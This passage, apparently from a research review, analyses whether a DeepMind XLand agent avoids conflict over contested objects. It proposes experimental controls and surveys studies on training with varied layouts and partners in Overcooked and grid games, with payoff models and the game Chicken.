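The yellow sphere starts to move once the co-player touches it, and a moving sphere is harder to pick up. An agent could learn to prefer still objects in games without conflict, for example because spheres roll down ramps. In the two-sphere game, this preference would look like avoiding conflict. An idle co-player alone would not distinguish the two explanations, because the yellow sphere would then stay still and both would predict an even choice. The control also needs the yellow sphere to move when no co-player wants it, which is easy to arrange on a slope.

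Other games in the study suggest that the fifth-generation agent had no general reluctance of this kind. In a game about stopping a sphere from rolling down a slope, it threw the sphere upwards and then used its body to block the way down. In a game modelled on rock-paper-scissors, it took a yellow sphere that a co-player was holding.

The second example also complicates the case for conflict avoidance. In that rock-paper-scissors game, the agent could earn reward by holding a purple, yellow or black sphere, provided the co-player's sphere did not cancel it. The co-player's only goal was to hold the yellow sphere. The agent could have earned reward without a fight by holding the purple one, but it took the yellow one and kept it while the co-player tried to get it back. This game differs from the two-sphere game in important ways, because the agent's reward depends directly on what its co-player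 is holding and the co-player already had the sphere. The account also describes typical behaviour without giving frequencies. Still, the same agent chose a contested object when an uncontested one would have served, so a high rate of avoidance in the two-sphere game does not show that it generally keeps out of other players' way.

#### A reaction to the co-player's first steps

The agent may notice which way its co-player walks and go the other way. By the definition used here, this counts as avoiding conflict if the agent could still have gone for the yellow sphere. But the agent might react the same way when there is no conflict. An agent that tends to avoid crowded routes, perhaps because other players used to remove it with their gadgets, would also turn away from a co-player who was only walking past the sphere.

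The experimenter could separate the two by giving the co-player an unrelated goal, for example by placing a yellow pyramid just beyond the yellow sphere and rewarding the co-player for standing near the pyramid. The co-player would then set off in the same direction as before but leave the sphere where it is. An agent can hardly tell the difference in the first second or two, so its first move is weak evidence. The test is whether agents that can wait or change course use the yellow sphere once the co-player has walked past it.

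A further control is to change the co-player during the episode. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) did this using Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and serve soup together. Their agent decided which of two jobs its partner should do, and each partner was faster at one of them. Halfway through a test episode, they replaced the partner with one whose strengths were reversed. An agent that keeps track of its partner's behaviour should then reassign the jobs, whereas one that settled on an arrangement in the first few seconds should keep it.

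In the two-sphere game, the experimenter could switch the co-player's goal from the purple sphere to the yellow one before either player had reached a sphere. An agent that kept watching the co-player would then turn from yellow to purple, while an agent that had committed after the first steps would keep heading for yellow, which both players now wanted.

Mon-Williams and colleagues also directly varied the abilities of the agent's partners and measured how closely the agent's decisions followed those abilities, over five kitchen layouts and ten random seeds. A comparable test in XLand would vary the co-player's goal. The 13 checkpoints differ in skill and habits but all have the same goal in this game, so the original test cannot show whether the agent's choice depends on the co-player's goal.

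### Choices, collisions and conflicts

The XLand test reports the share of uncontested choices, which describes what one player does, but a conflict involves two players. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents built on language models, uses a single-round version of Chicken to measure how often players choose the aggressive option, how often they concede and how often both are aggressive at once. The rate at which both are aggressive cannot be calculated from the other two. Two players who are each aggressive in 50 rounds out of 100 will never clash if they take turns perfectly, will clash in about 25 rounds if they choose independently, and will clash in 50 if they always make the same choice.

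The XLand measure has a similar gap. A co-player from an early checkpoint may wander without going near the yellow sphere. If the flexible player then takes that sphere, the measure counts this as a failure to avoid conflict, even though the two players never competed for it.

Collisions are easy to count, but they are a weaker measure of conflict over objects. Two players can bump into each other on a ramp while carrying different spheres. They can also fight over a sphere from a distance, because XLand players hold objects with a beam, and two of them can hold the same object at once. Counting collisions makes sense in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, where the agents must avoid them. But since the first collision ends the episode, the count shows only whether the agents crashed, not how often they got in each other's way.

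A third approach is to log each conflict when the players make their choices. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) does this in STAT, a grid world where a team of agents divides up tasks. Each free agent selects a task, travels to it and carries it out. If several agents select the same task, the closest one gets it and the others must idle for one step. The log records selections before this rule applies, so it includes the choices of agents that didn't get their task.

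At each decision, STAT records the number of conflicts, which are tasks that more than one agent selected, and forced idling, which is the number of agents left idle because another agent got the task they selected. If three agents select the same task, that is one conflict and two idle agents. If two agents select one task and two others select another, that is two conflicts and also two idle agents. Cardei and colleagues also divide these counts by the number of occasions on which agents had to decide, so that a team doesn't appear more prone to conflict simply because it had more decisions to make.

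Policies with almost the same return can differ widely on these measures. Cardei and colleagues made 276 comparisons between pairs of training methods, with five random seeds for each method. In 121 of these comparisons, the returns were within 1% of each other. In 31 of those 121, about a quarter, one method produced at least twice as many conflicts as the other, and in 38, forced idling differed at least twofold. Returns were within 3% in 244 comparisons, and conflicts differed at least twofold in 76 of them. These figures show that return is a poor guide to conflict, but some of the gaps may have little practical importance, because ratios can exaggerate differences when both counts are small.

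Cardei and colleagues also penalized agents for losing a contested task, which is a more direct test because it changes only one part of the training. The rate of conflict fell by 22.4%, 11.7% and 3.8% for the three training methods they tried. The agents' return on the original tasks, not counting the penalty, changed by less than 0.4% in every case.

Agents can have little conflict because they are doing little. In a warehouse simulation with four agents, interference cancelled 0.16% of movements under one method and 2.27% under another, but the first method's team made 0.12 deliveries per episode while the second's made 2.7. In the two-sphere game, an agent that stands still also never contests the yellow sphere, which is another reason to report how often an agent moves neither sphere.

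STAT is a cooperative environment whose agents share a single reward and train with their teammates, so its results do not show how agents treat strangers. Its method of recording conflicts would still work in XLand. For each episode, the experimenter could log which sphere each player first headed for while both spheres were free, whether both players later held the same one, and which sphere reached the orange floor. Two players heading for the yellow sphere would count as a conflict. A flexible player that headed for the purple sphere while the yellow one was within reach would count as avoiding conflict. One that turned to the purple sphere after losing the yellow one would count as yielding.

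### Attempts to repeat the test

No one appears to have published a replication of the two-sphere test. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) point out in *XLand-MiniGrid* that the XLand environment is not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat the test directly. They also note that a single training run of AdA, the XLand agent's successor, takes five weeks, which few academic groups could manage.

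DeepMind's later paper *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* includes 28 hand-written multiplayer tasks, but it trained its multiplayer agent, AdA, on cooperative games and tested it on cooperation, not on avoiding conflict. It did use the kind of control that the two-sphere test lacked. On cooperative tasks that one player could solve alone, AdA scored much better with a copy of itself than with a co-player that acted at random, which showed that the second player's behaviour made a difference.

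DeepMind could run most of the missing controls on the original 13 checkpoints if it still has them. Anyone else would have to train new agents in a different environment. XLand-MiniGrid is free and runs at millions of steps per second, fast enough to make dozens of training runs practical. Its grid would also make it easy to arrange equal distances in many layouts, but researchers would need to add a second player with its own goal. Such a study could show whether training on varied games tends to produce conflict avoidance, but not why the 2021 agent chose the purple sphere.

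## Whether varied tasks or varied partners produce the behaviour

The XLand agent trained with varied worlds, goals and co-players all at once, so it is impossible to tell from its behaviour which kind of variety led it to leave the yellow sphere alone. Stooke and colleagues report no comparison agent that trained with many co-players in one world, or with one co-player in many worlds. Other researchers have separated the effects of varied tasks and varied partners in smaller games, most of them cooperative.

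The effects of varied tasks and varied partners can never be fully separated, because a co-player's behaviour depends on its goal and surroundings as well as its policy. In XLand, even a single co-player would have behaved very differently from one game to the next. The smaller games remove part of this problem by keeping the goal fixed and changing only the layout. Their findings may therefore not carry over to XLand, where the players' goals also varied.

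### Levels and co-players, one at a time

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) used four grid games to test separately the effects of varying the levels (layouts of a game) and varying the partners.

| Game | Players | What earns reward | Effect of more varied co-players |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | 6 | Each player collects apples, which regrow only near other apples | None found |
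| Traffic Navigation | 8 | Each player reaches its own destinations and loses reward for collisions | None found |
| Overcooked | 2 | Both players earn reward for every dish delivered | Higher reward |
| Capture the Flag | 4 | Two teams compete for flags | Stronger teams |

In the first test, agents trained only with copies of themselves on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated levels, then played on 100 new levels. More training levels improved performance on the new levels in all four games, and at around 1,000 levels the gap between familiar and new levels had almost vanished. In some games, however, training on more levels reduced performance on familiar ones. In Capture the Flag, the teams' Elo rating, a measure of playing strength borrowed from chess, rose from 258 to 1369 on new levels as the number of training levels grew. On a familiar level it peaked at 1245 with 100 training levels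 and fell to 1124 with 10,000.

The second test used a single level and varied the number of agents that trained together, from one to eight, or up to sixteen in Capture the Flag. To check that larger groups were more varied, McKee and colleagues estimated the probability that two agents drawn from a group would act differently in the same state. This probability rose with group size in every game. The agents then played with members of other groups on the level they had trained on.

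In Capture the Flag, the rating rose from 751 for agents trained only with themselves to 1145 for agents from groups of sixteen. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of d points gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so agents from groups of sixteen would win about 91% of matches against agents trained only with themselves. Most of the gain came by groups of eight, and going from eight to sixteen added only 22 points, which gives an expected score of 53%. Group size also had a clear effect in Overcooked (F = 5.2, where F compares the differences between group sizes with the scatter within them). F was 0.06 for HarvestPatch and 0.22 for Traffic Navigation, so the differences between group sizes there were smaller than chance alone would usually produce.

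Those two games most resemble the XLand case. Players earn reward individually and can get in each other's way over apples or narrow passages. Yet agents trained only with copies of themselves did as well among strangers as agents trained in groups of eight. Perhaps eight copies of one policy, with different starting places and destinations, already produce traffic as varied as strangers would. The test could also have missed a modest effect, since it had only five training runs for each group size. Reward in Traffic Navigation depends on both speed and collisions, so two groups with equal reward may still collide at different rates.

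One result from HarvestPatch bears more directly on avoidance. McKee and colleagues mixed agents that had trained on different numbers of levels. The highest rewards went to agents trained on one level who played among agents trained on 10,000, and the lowest went to agents trained on 10,000 levels who played among agents trained on one. Training on varied levels may have made agents less aggressive, which left more apples for their neighbours. Players in this game can fire a beam that removes a rival for a while, so agents could differ a great deal in aggression. But the same rewards would result if agents trained on many levels simply harvested more slowly. Counting beam shots and contested apple patches would help to decide between the two explanations.

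### One partner, many kitchens

In Overcooked, McKee and colleagues also found that agents trained on more levels earned more reward with strangers on new levels. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) varied the layouts much more in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their method, Cross-environment Cooperation (CEC), trains one agent in self-play on a newly generated layout in each episode. They argue that varied layouts can prepare an agent for strangers better than varied partners can, even though the agent trains only with itself.

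Two methods compared with CEC vary the partner instead of the task. Fictitious co-play (FCP) first trains a group of agents by self-play and saves checkpoints along the way, so the group includes both beginners and experts. It then trains a new agent to do as well as possible with all of them. Efficient End-to-End Training (E3T) also uses self-play, but it makes the agent's partner, a copy of itself, act partly at random. It also trains an extra network to predict other players' actions.

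#### The Dual Destination game

The first comparison used a small open grid with two green cells, where two agents start on opposite sides. The agents lose 1 point per step and earn 3 points for every step on which they occupy different green cells. If both go to the same cell, they earn nothing. In the fixed version, the two cells are equally far from both agents, so it doesn't matter which agent takes which cell.

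An agent that responded perfectly to its partner would walk for three steps and then gain 2 points a step for the remaining 97. As a share of the 200 points available to an agent that started on its cell, that is

(97 × 2 − 3 × 1) / 200 = 0.955.

CEC agents trained with random starting points and random green cells, and never saw the fixed version. When paired with unfamiliar partners on it, they scored 0.931 (standard error 0.013). Ordinary self-play agents did badly with unfamiliar partners, even though they had trained on the fixed version. FCP agents did better with unfamiliar partners on the fixed version, but failed once the green cells moved.

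On a fixed grid, a pair of agents can settle on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner that learned the opposite. When the cells move every episode, that rule stops working, so the agents have to use the positions of the cells and players. An unfamiliar partner may well have learned the same position-based rule, such as going to the nearer cell.

The score also indicates how quickly the agents settled on different cells. The shortfall of 0.024 equals 4.8 points an episode. Each step of delay lowers an agent's score by 3 points, because it loses 1 instead of gaining 2, so the average delay was about 1.6 steps. The average doesn't show whether the agents usually headed for different cells immediately (avoidance) or sometimes set off for the same cell until one turned back (yielding).

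CEC kept its lead in harder versions of the game, but its scores fell. When agents could see only the nine cells around them, CEC scored 0.74, FCP 0.61 and ordinary self-play 0.03. When the grid had a pink pair of cells as well as the green pair, and agents could use either, CEC scored 0.404 on the fixed layout, FCP 0.251 and self-play 0.083. Varied layouts were evidently less effective when partners had to choose among more arrangements that were equally good.

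This game is the closest in these studies to the two-sphere game, since each player has two places to go and one may be taken. But a player gains nothing here by winning a contested cell, whereas the flexible player in the two-sphere game earns full reward with the contested sphere.

#### Generated kitchens

For the larger test, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that generates up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable Overcooked kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five layouts that most earlier studies used and scatters pots, onions, plates and serving hatches around them. Every method had 3 billion training steps. The FCP and E3T agents trained separately on each of the five original layouts, while the CEC agents did not train on any of them.

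FCP and E3T agents scored zero in all 100 newly generated kitchens. This shows that practice with varied partners in one kitchen does not teach an agent to cook in another. It is only weak evidence of how these agents handle new partners, because an agent that can't cook will fail with any partner. The five original layouts give a more informative comparison. FCP and E3T agents had trained in those kitchens, so only the partner was new to them. CEC agents scored higher on average with independently trained partners, even though the kitchen was also new to them.

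Two features of the test weaken this result. The generator had reused the walls of the original kitchens, so only the positions of the objects were new to CEC agents. Each agent's partner also came from another run of the same method. If every CEC agent had learned to walk clockwise, they would do well together without being able to adapt to anyone. Jha and colleagues checked for this by pairing agents trained with different methods, and CEC agents worked with the others about as well as the population-trained agents did.

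The CEC agent also received another 100 million training steps, a thirtieth of its earlier training, on a single original layout. This made it better with unfamiliar partners on that layout but worse on the 100 new ones.

### Fewer collisions with people

Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people to play with the agents, 40 in each of two kitchens where cooks circulate around a central counter and can meet head on. On average, CEC agents collided with people less often than any other agents did. People delivered more with CEC agents than with FCP agents, but less than with E3T agents, which had trained in those two kitchens. People still rated CEC agents higher than E3T agents on average, and found CEC agents the most adaptive, the most consistent and the least frustrating.

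Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC agents learned a general norm of keeping out of other players' way, because doing so helps in many kitchens. The collision counts are also compatible with other explanations. For example, an agent that does less will bump into people less, which might explain some of the difference from E3T. This cannot explain the difference from FCP, since CEC agents delivered more than FCP agents and still collided less.

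Another possibility is that CEC agents collided less only because they had not settled into a fixed route. In one of the two kitchens, maps of the agents' movements show that ordinary self-play agents kept to a fixed route around the counter, whereas a CEC agent spread its time more evenly. An agent on a fixed route runs into anyone who circulates in the other direction, so a less rigid agent would have fewer such collisions even if it had no tendency to step aside.

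The human partners may also have done some of the avoiding. If CEC agents were as consistent as the ratings indicate, people could predict where the agents would go and walk around them. Replaying the same recorded human movements to every agent would rule this out, because the recorded movements would not change in response to the agent.

Even if the norm is real, agents have a reason to learn it in Overcooked that they lack in XLand's two-sphere game. Both cooks earn the same reward for every dish, so an agent that lets its partner through is rewarded for what the partner then delivers, and a blocked passage reduces the reward for both. The flexible player in XLand earned nothing from its co-player's success. The collision counts therefore show at most that varied layouts can produce avoidance among players with a common interest.

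### Strange partners or strange situations

Varied layouts may help agents work with strangers simply by making fewer situations unfamiliar. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents in the standard Overcooked kitchens fail with new partners mostly because those partners lead them into unfamiliar situations. When a person leaves plates on several counters, for example, an agent may stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion.

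One experiment tested this by comparing two groups of ten agents. The first group trained by ordinary self-play. The second also trained by self-play, but each episode began from a state recorded in games between different agents. Every agent in both groups trained only with copies of itself. The table gives the gap between each group's self-play and cross-play scores.

| Kitchen | Gap with ordinary starts | Gap with varied starts |
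|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 |

The total gap over the five kitchens falls by 55%, from 285 to 128. Unfamiliar situations therefore explain a large part of the agents' difficulty with new partners, but not all of it. In Coordination Ring, 60% of the gap remains. The varied starts also contained some information about other agents, because they came from games between different agents.

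This account fits the good scores of CEC agents, since training in thousands of kitchens would expose them to a wide range of states. It explains much less about why they avoid conflict, because an agent that can act sensibly from any state is as able to take a contested object as to leave it.

### Varying both together

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports that CEC's success in the Dual Destination game did not carry over to a foraging game. The foraging game has two goal locations, and the agents earn reward only if both reach the same one and stay there. They therefore have to converge, which is the reverse of what a contested object requires. CEC agents did well with familiar partners when the goals moved to new places. When both the goal locations and the partners were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with the paper's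 own method. Training on varied layouts had not stopped them from forming private conventions about where to meet.

Similar conventions turned up in Overcooked. In one state in Coordination Ring, some CEC-trained agents set off clockwise around the counter and others anticlockwise.

The paper's method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), uses these differences. It first trains several agents by self-play on generated layouts and keeps early, middle and late checkpoints of each. It then trains a new agent with these checkpoints as partners, again on generated layouts. The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only if it anticipates its partner's actions. CECP agents scored higher than CEC agents with unfamiliar partners, both on the five original Overcooked layouts and on 100 new ones.

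This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varied partners, because CECP adds the prediction task as well as the pool, and performance dropped clearly without that task. The pool also wasn't especially varied. On a measure of how much agents' action probabilities differ in the same state, CECP's pool scored 0.299, compared with 0.309 for FCP's pool and 0.429 for the most varied pool tested. If that measure captures the relevant kind of variety, CECP's advantage over FCP came mainly from the layouts and the prediction task.

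Jha and colleagues had earlier tried to combine the two kinds of variety by adding E3T's random partner to CEC, but the score on the five original layouts fell from 130.51 to 28.21. With the same amount of training, the combined method reached about half the reward of CEC alone. Jha and colleagues suspect that it needed larger networks and more training. A partner that acts at random is also a poor substitute for an unfamiliar partner with settled habits, because there is little to learn from its behaviour.

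The CECP paper states that nobody had successfully combined varied partners and layouts before, but You, Ha and colleagues (2025) had some success a year earlier in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. They used 6,000 generated kitchens and a pool of earlier copies of the agent, much like the pool in XLand. Their program favoured the pairings of partner and kitchen in which the agent scored lowest. When partnered with a program that imitates human play on five new kitchens, their agents outscored agents trained by self-play on randomly chosen kitchens. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* generates partners during training, with an optional extension that selects partners and layouts together.

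#### How people rated the combined method

In the CECP study, 73 people each played one game with each of six kinds of agent, including FCP, CEC and CECP agents. They delivered the most with CECP agents, which they also rated lowest on "The agent frequently got in my way" and on frustration, and highest on adapting to the player.

The first rating comes closest to measuring conflict in this study, but it records people's impressions, and they may judge a helpful partner less obstructive even if it blocks them just as often. The study also left out E3T, which had scored higher than CEC when paired with people, so it can't show whether the combined method beats the best earlier one in a familiar kitchen.

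Another part of the study comes closer to the control that the two-sphere test lacked. The experimenters compared a CECP agent's actions in states it had visited often with partners from all three stages of training. In all five kitchens, its actions depended on the partner's stage more than chance would explain. In one state in Cramped Room, the agent tended to move away from an early-stage partner. Since the scene was the same each time, the difference must come from what the agent had seen of the partner earlier in the episode. This one example shows an agent adjusting how much room it gives to suit the particular partner, but it was chosen because the difference was large, and the partners differed in skill rather than in goals.

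#### What counts as a varied partner

A large pool of partners can still lack variety. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to describe different styles of play and write each one as a program. An agent trained with these programs was then tested with partners that people had scripted separately. In Overcooked, FCP agents scored zero with their worst partner in every run. Agents trained with the generated partners averaged 31.2 with theirs, but the standard deviation was 44.6 over five runs, so at least one run must have scored far higher than the others.

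XLand's six co-player policies may likewise have had fewer than six styles of play, since four came from one lineage. Variety among co-players may also affect whether an agent learns to adapt. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) found that agents in repeated dilemmas needed a mixed pool of opponents to learn to adapt within an episode.

### Changing the objective instead

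Researchers can also leave the training set alone and change what the agent optimises. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) train each agent against an imagined adversary that takes its partner's place. The adversary tries to lower the agent's return but is penalised for straying from what the partner would do, so the agent prepares for plausible lapses rather than sabotage.

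The test used a version of Overcooked in which an agent loses 0.2 points for moving and 2 points for colliding. In all 30 runs with ordinary training, one agent in each pair learned to stay put and let the other do the work. When trained with the adversary, both agents contributed, and they did better with new partners.

### Choosing a training set

For an agent that will work with strangers in one known place, these results favour training with varied partners in that place. E3T agents, which trained this way, got the best scores with people in familiar kitchens. If it matters more that people find the agent easy to work with, CEC's ratings are a reason to train first on varied layouts and perhaps finish with some training in the known place. The developer should then keep a copy from before that last step, in case the agent later has to work somewhere else.

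Varied layouts matter most for an agent that will face new places, and no number of partners in a single place can replace them. The results of McKee and colleagues suggest that about a thousand levels may be enough in simple grid games. CEC also takes less compute than FCP because it trains one agent and doesn't need a pool of partners first.

Adding varied partners makes sense if the agent has formed private conventions, which a developer can check by comparing self-play with cross-play on new layouts. If the gap is large, as in the foraging game, the partners should come from separate training runs. Adding random actions to the agent's own copy is easier, but that combination failed for Jha and colleagues.

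None of this advice can safely be applied to agents with separate interests. The evidence for varied partners comes from games where partners share a reward or belong to the same team. McKee and colleagues found no benefit from varied partners in the two games with individual rewards.

### The experiment nobody has reported

To show what made the XLand agent avoid conflict, an experiment would have to vary worlds and co-players separately and measure avoidance in a contested-object game. *MAESTRO* (2023) comes close, because it selects worlds and co-players jointly in competitive games. But those games are zero-sum, so one player's gain is always the other's loss and no choice of object can satisfy both.

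The basic design has four groups of agents, all with the same amount of training:

| | One co-player policy | Many co-player policies |
|---|---|---|
| One world | Group A | Group B |
| Many worlds | Group C | Group D |

Each player would earn only its own reward. Training would exclude the two-sphere game and its close variants, so that agents are not trained directly on the behaviour the experiment is meant to explain. The test co-players would come from separate training runs. The experiment would measure the effect defined earlier, which is how much the agent's choice of object shifts when the co-player needs the other one.

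Suppose the effect is 5 points in group A, 15 in B, 20 in C and 45 in D. If the effects of the two kinds of variety just added together, group D would show 15 + 20 − 5 = 30 points. The other 15 would come from combining the two, and varying one factor at a time would not reveal them.

Detecting such a difference would take many training runs. If separate runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of a ten-run group has a standard error of 4.7 points. The combined effect depends on the averages of all four groups, so its standard error is twice as large, about 9.5 points, and a true effect of 15 points could easily be mistaken for chance. Forty runs per group would reduce the combined effect's standard error to 4.7 points. That would take 160 runs in total, which is infeasible in the original XLand but conceivable in a fast grid world.

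The design should also vary the players' goals, which the kitchen studies held constant. Half of the agents in each group could train with the same pair of goals throughout, and the other half with goals that change from game to game. An agent whose co-player always has the same goal never has to work out which object is contested. Changing goals may therefore matter more for conflict avoidance than new worlds or new co-players.

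## When avoiding conflict raises or lowers returns

Leaving contested objects alone raises an agent's return only if contesting them would have earned it less, whatever kind of training taught it to avoid them. That depends on how good the alternative is, how strong the rival is and what the agent can still earn after losing a contest.

### A simple payoff model

Let A be the return from the uncontested object, B the return from the contested object if the agent keeps it, and p the chance that it does. If an agent that loses the contest earns nothing, avoiding conflict pays when

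A > pB.

Suppose an episode lasts 900 steps, as in XLand, and the agent earns 1 point a step once it has an object in place. It needs 100 steps for the contested object and 200 for the uncontested one, so B = 800 and A = 700. With invented chances of winning, the better choice depends on the rival:

| Rival | p | Return from contesting (pB) | Return from avoiding (A) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
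| Weak | 0.95 | 760 | 700 | Contest |
| Strong | 0.40 | 320 | 700 | Avoid |

The break-even chance is A/B = 0.875. An agent that can tell weak rivals from strong ones should contest the object only against weak ones. An agent that can't tell them apart has to treat them all the same way, and contesting is better only if more than about 86% of them are weak. Always avoiding conflict can therefore raise an agent's average return, even though the agent gives up 60 points whenever the rival is weak.

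In many games, an agent that loses the contest can still go to the other object. If it then earns F, contesting is worth

pB + (1 − p)F.

Suppose the strong rival wins the object at step 100 and the agent needs another 200 steps to put the other object in place, so F = 600. Contesting is then worth 0.4 × 800 + 0.6 × 600 = 680, and the advantage of avoiding conflict shrinks from 380 points to 20.

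Discounting further weakens the incentive to avoid conflict if rivals take the object late in the episode. With XLand's discount factor of 0.99, the first 300 steps of reward make up about 95% of the discounted value of holding an object to the end of the episode. An agent that loses the object after those steps gives up 500 of its 800 points, but only about 5% of the discounted value. Training therefore does little to reinforce avoidance, even though avoidance would clearly raise the undiscounted return.

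### Steady scores in the two-sphere test

In the two-sphere test, the spheres were equally far away and the flexible player earned the same reward for either, so A equals B. In the simple model, avoiding conflict therefore raises the flexible player's expected return whenever the co-player has any chance of winning the yellow sphere.

Stooke and colleagues found no such gain on average. In self-play, the flexible player's score held steady as it avoided conflict more. But an early checkpoint that did not avoid conflict earned less and less as its co-players became better trained.

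Together, these findings are puzzling, because if contesting the yellow sphere lowered the early checkpoint's reward, later checkpoints should have earned more by contesting it less. One possible explanation is that the co-player improves along with the agent in self-play, and a stronger co-player can cancel the gain from avoidance.

To see how, let a be the share of episodes in which the flexible player avoids conflict. Leaving aside what it can earn after a lost contest, its average return is

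R = aA + (1 − a)pB.

Suppose A and B are both 800. An early flexible player avoids conflict in 50% of episodes and a late one in 90%. The flexible player keeps the yellow sphere in 90% of its contests with an early co-player, but in only 50% with a late one. These invented numbers give the following returns:

| | Early co-player (p = 0.9) | Late co-player (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Early flexible player (a = 0.5) | 760 | 600 |
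| Late flexible player (a = 0.9) | 792 | 760 |

Self-play scores can stay steady even when avoidance brings a large benefit. In self-play, the flexible player earns 760 both early and late. With a late co-player, however, the early flexible player earns only 600 (top row), 160 points less than the late one. The early checkpoint's score fell in much the same way in the actual test.

The gain from avoiding conflict could also be small. If a flexible player that loses the yellow sphere can fetch the purple one and still earn 700, it would earn an average of 0.5 × 800 + 0.5 × 700 = 750 points from a contest with a late co-player, only 50 fewer than from avoiding it. Raising the rate of avoidance from 50% to 90% would then add 20 points, less than 3%.

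It is also possible that avoidance brought no benefit in this game. Stooke and colleagues attribute the change in behaviour purely to the agent's training tasks. The two-sphere game was not one of them, so a habit that raised returns in training may not have done so here.

The co-player may have gained even if the flexible player did not. In the example above, the co-player earns 800 when the flexible player leaves it the yellow sphere, but otherwise has to win the contest to earn that much. Its average return rises from 440 in the early pair to 760 in the late pair, while the flexible player's stays at 760. An experimenter who looks only at the flexible player's score would miss the co-player's gain.

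### Separating the agent's progress from its co-player's

The full table of 169 matchups could separate the two players' effects. Suppose the rows are the flexible player's checkpoints and the columns are the co-player's, both ordered from least to most trained. The self-play scores then lie on the diagonal, where both players change at every step. Moving down a column changes only the flexible player, and moving along a row changes only the co-player.

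The early checkpoint's falling score appears along a row near the top. The natural comparison is with the bottom row, where the flexible player is the most trained checkpoint. If avoidance protects an agent from strong rivals, scores should fall less along the bottom row than along the upper one. The last column shows whether later flexible players earn more with the same strong co-player. Stooke and colleagues do not discuss either comparison.

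Even these comparisons mix avoidance with other skills. A later checkpoint probably also carries spheres faster and wins more contests, so it could earn more without avoiding conflict more often. XLand agents receive their goal as an input, so the experimenter could get around this problem by measuring each option separately. Giving a flexible player the purple sphere as its only goal would measure A, and giving it the yellow sphere instead would measure what contesting earns. The second measurement would be approximate, because an agent with no alternative may fight longer for the yellow sphere.

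The experimenter could also inspect the network's goal attention module, which estimates a return for each option. If the agent avoids the yellow sphere because it expects to lose it, the estimate for yellow should drop when the co-player heads that way. If the estimates stay equal and the agent still goes to the purple sphere, its choice has some other cause. Stooke and colleagues found these estimates reasonably coherent, since the estimate for a whole goal was at least as high as the estimate for its best option about 90% of the time.

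### Chicken and its equilibria

The flexible player in the two-sphere game loses nothing by giving way, because the purple sphere is just as good. Chicken is harder because each player does best when the other gives way. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) illustrates Chicken with two cars approaching an intersection from different roads. From best to worst, the outcomes for a driver are going while the other stops, both stopping, stopping while the other goes, and a crash.

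Stooke and colleagues used these payoffs for their version, with the agent's payoff first:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Agent dominates | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The agent does better by doing the opposite of its co-player. It gets a reward of 2 instead of 1 by dominating a co-player that cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 by cooperating with one that dominates. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in which one player dominates and the other cooperates. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could gain by switching.

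The game also has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random. If the co-player dominates with probability q, the agent earns 1 by cooperating and 2(1 − q) by dominating. These returns are equal at q = 1/2, so each player dominates half the time and earns 1 on average, and they clash in a quarter of games.

With these payoffs, a cooperator earns 1 whatever the other player does, whereas in ordinary Chicken a driver who stops would prefer the other driver to stop too. Mutual cooperation is not the best outcome for the pair, because if one player switches to dominating, that player gains a point and the other loses nothing. Players who took turns dominating would average 1.5 each.

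Taking turns requires some way to settle whose turn it is. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* mentions traffic lights and the rule of yielding to the right. Both can support a correlated equilibrium, in which players act on a shared signal and neither gains by ignoring it. A player's identity can also settle who yields. In the group version of Chicken in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), agents meet in random pairs and observe only which opponent they face. An agent can learn to yield to one opponent and not to another, but such a rule doesn't cover opponents it has never met.

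Biologists know Chicken as the Hawk-Dove game. In the version in *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchy* (2021), two players contest a resource worth V, and a fight does damage C, which is greater than V. A Hawk takes the whole resource from a Dove, two Doves split it, and two Hawks each get (V − C)/2. In the equilibrium where both players randomize, each chooses Hawk with probability V/C, so players fight less often as C rises. If V = 4 and C = 10, each chooses Hawk 40% of the time and the average payoff is 1.2, whereas two Doves would get 2 each. XLand rewards can't be negative, so players who fight there lose only the reward they could have earned in the meantime.

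### What the XLand version of Chicken measured

XLand has no buttons for cooperating and dominating, so Stooke and colleagues had to express the choice through goals. Both players had the same goal, with one cooperative option and two dominating ones:

| Option | Who must see the yellow pyramid | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | The co-player | The yellow cube and yellow sphere have a clear line of sight; the black and purple pyramids do not |
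| Dominate, first way | The player but not the co-player | The black cube and black sphere have a clear line of sight |
| Dominate, second way | The player but not the co-player | The purple cube and purple sphere have a clear line of sight |

Two players can't both dominate, because each would have to be the only one who sees the yellow pyramid. A player can cooperate whether the other dominates or cooperates.

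The payoff of 2 counts the two ways to dominate, but an XLand player earns at most 1 point per step, however many of its goal's options are met. Measured in points per step, each player gets 1 unless both try to dominate, in which case each gets 0. By this measure, an agent never earns less by cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

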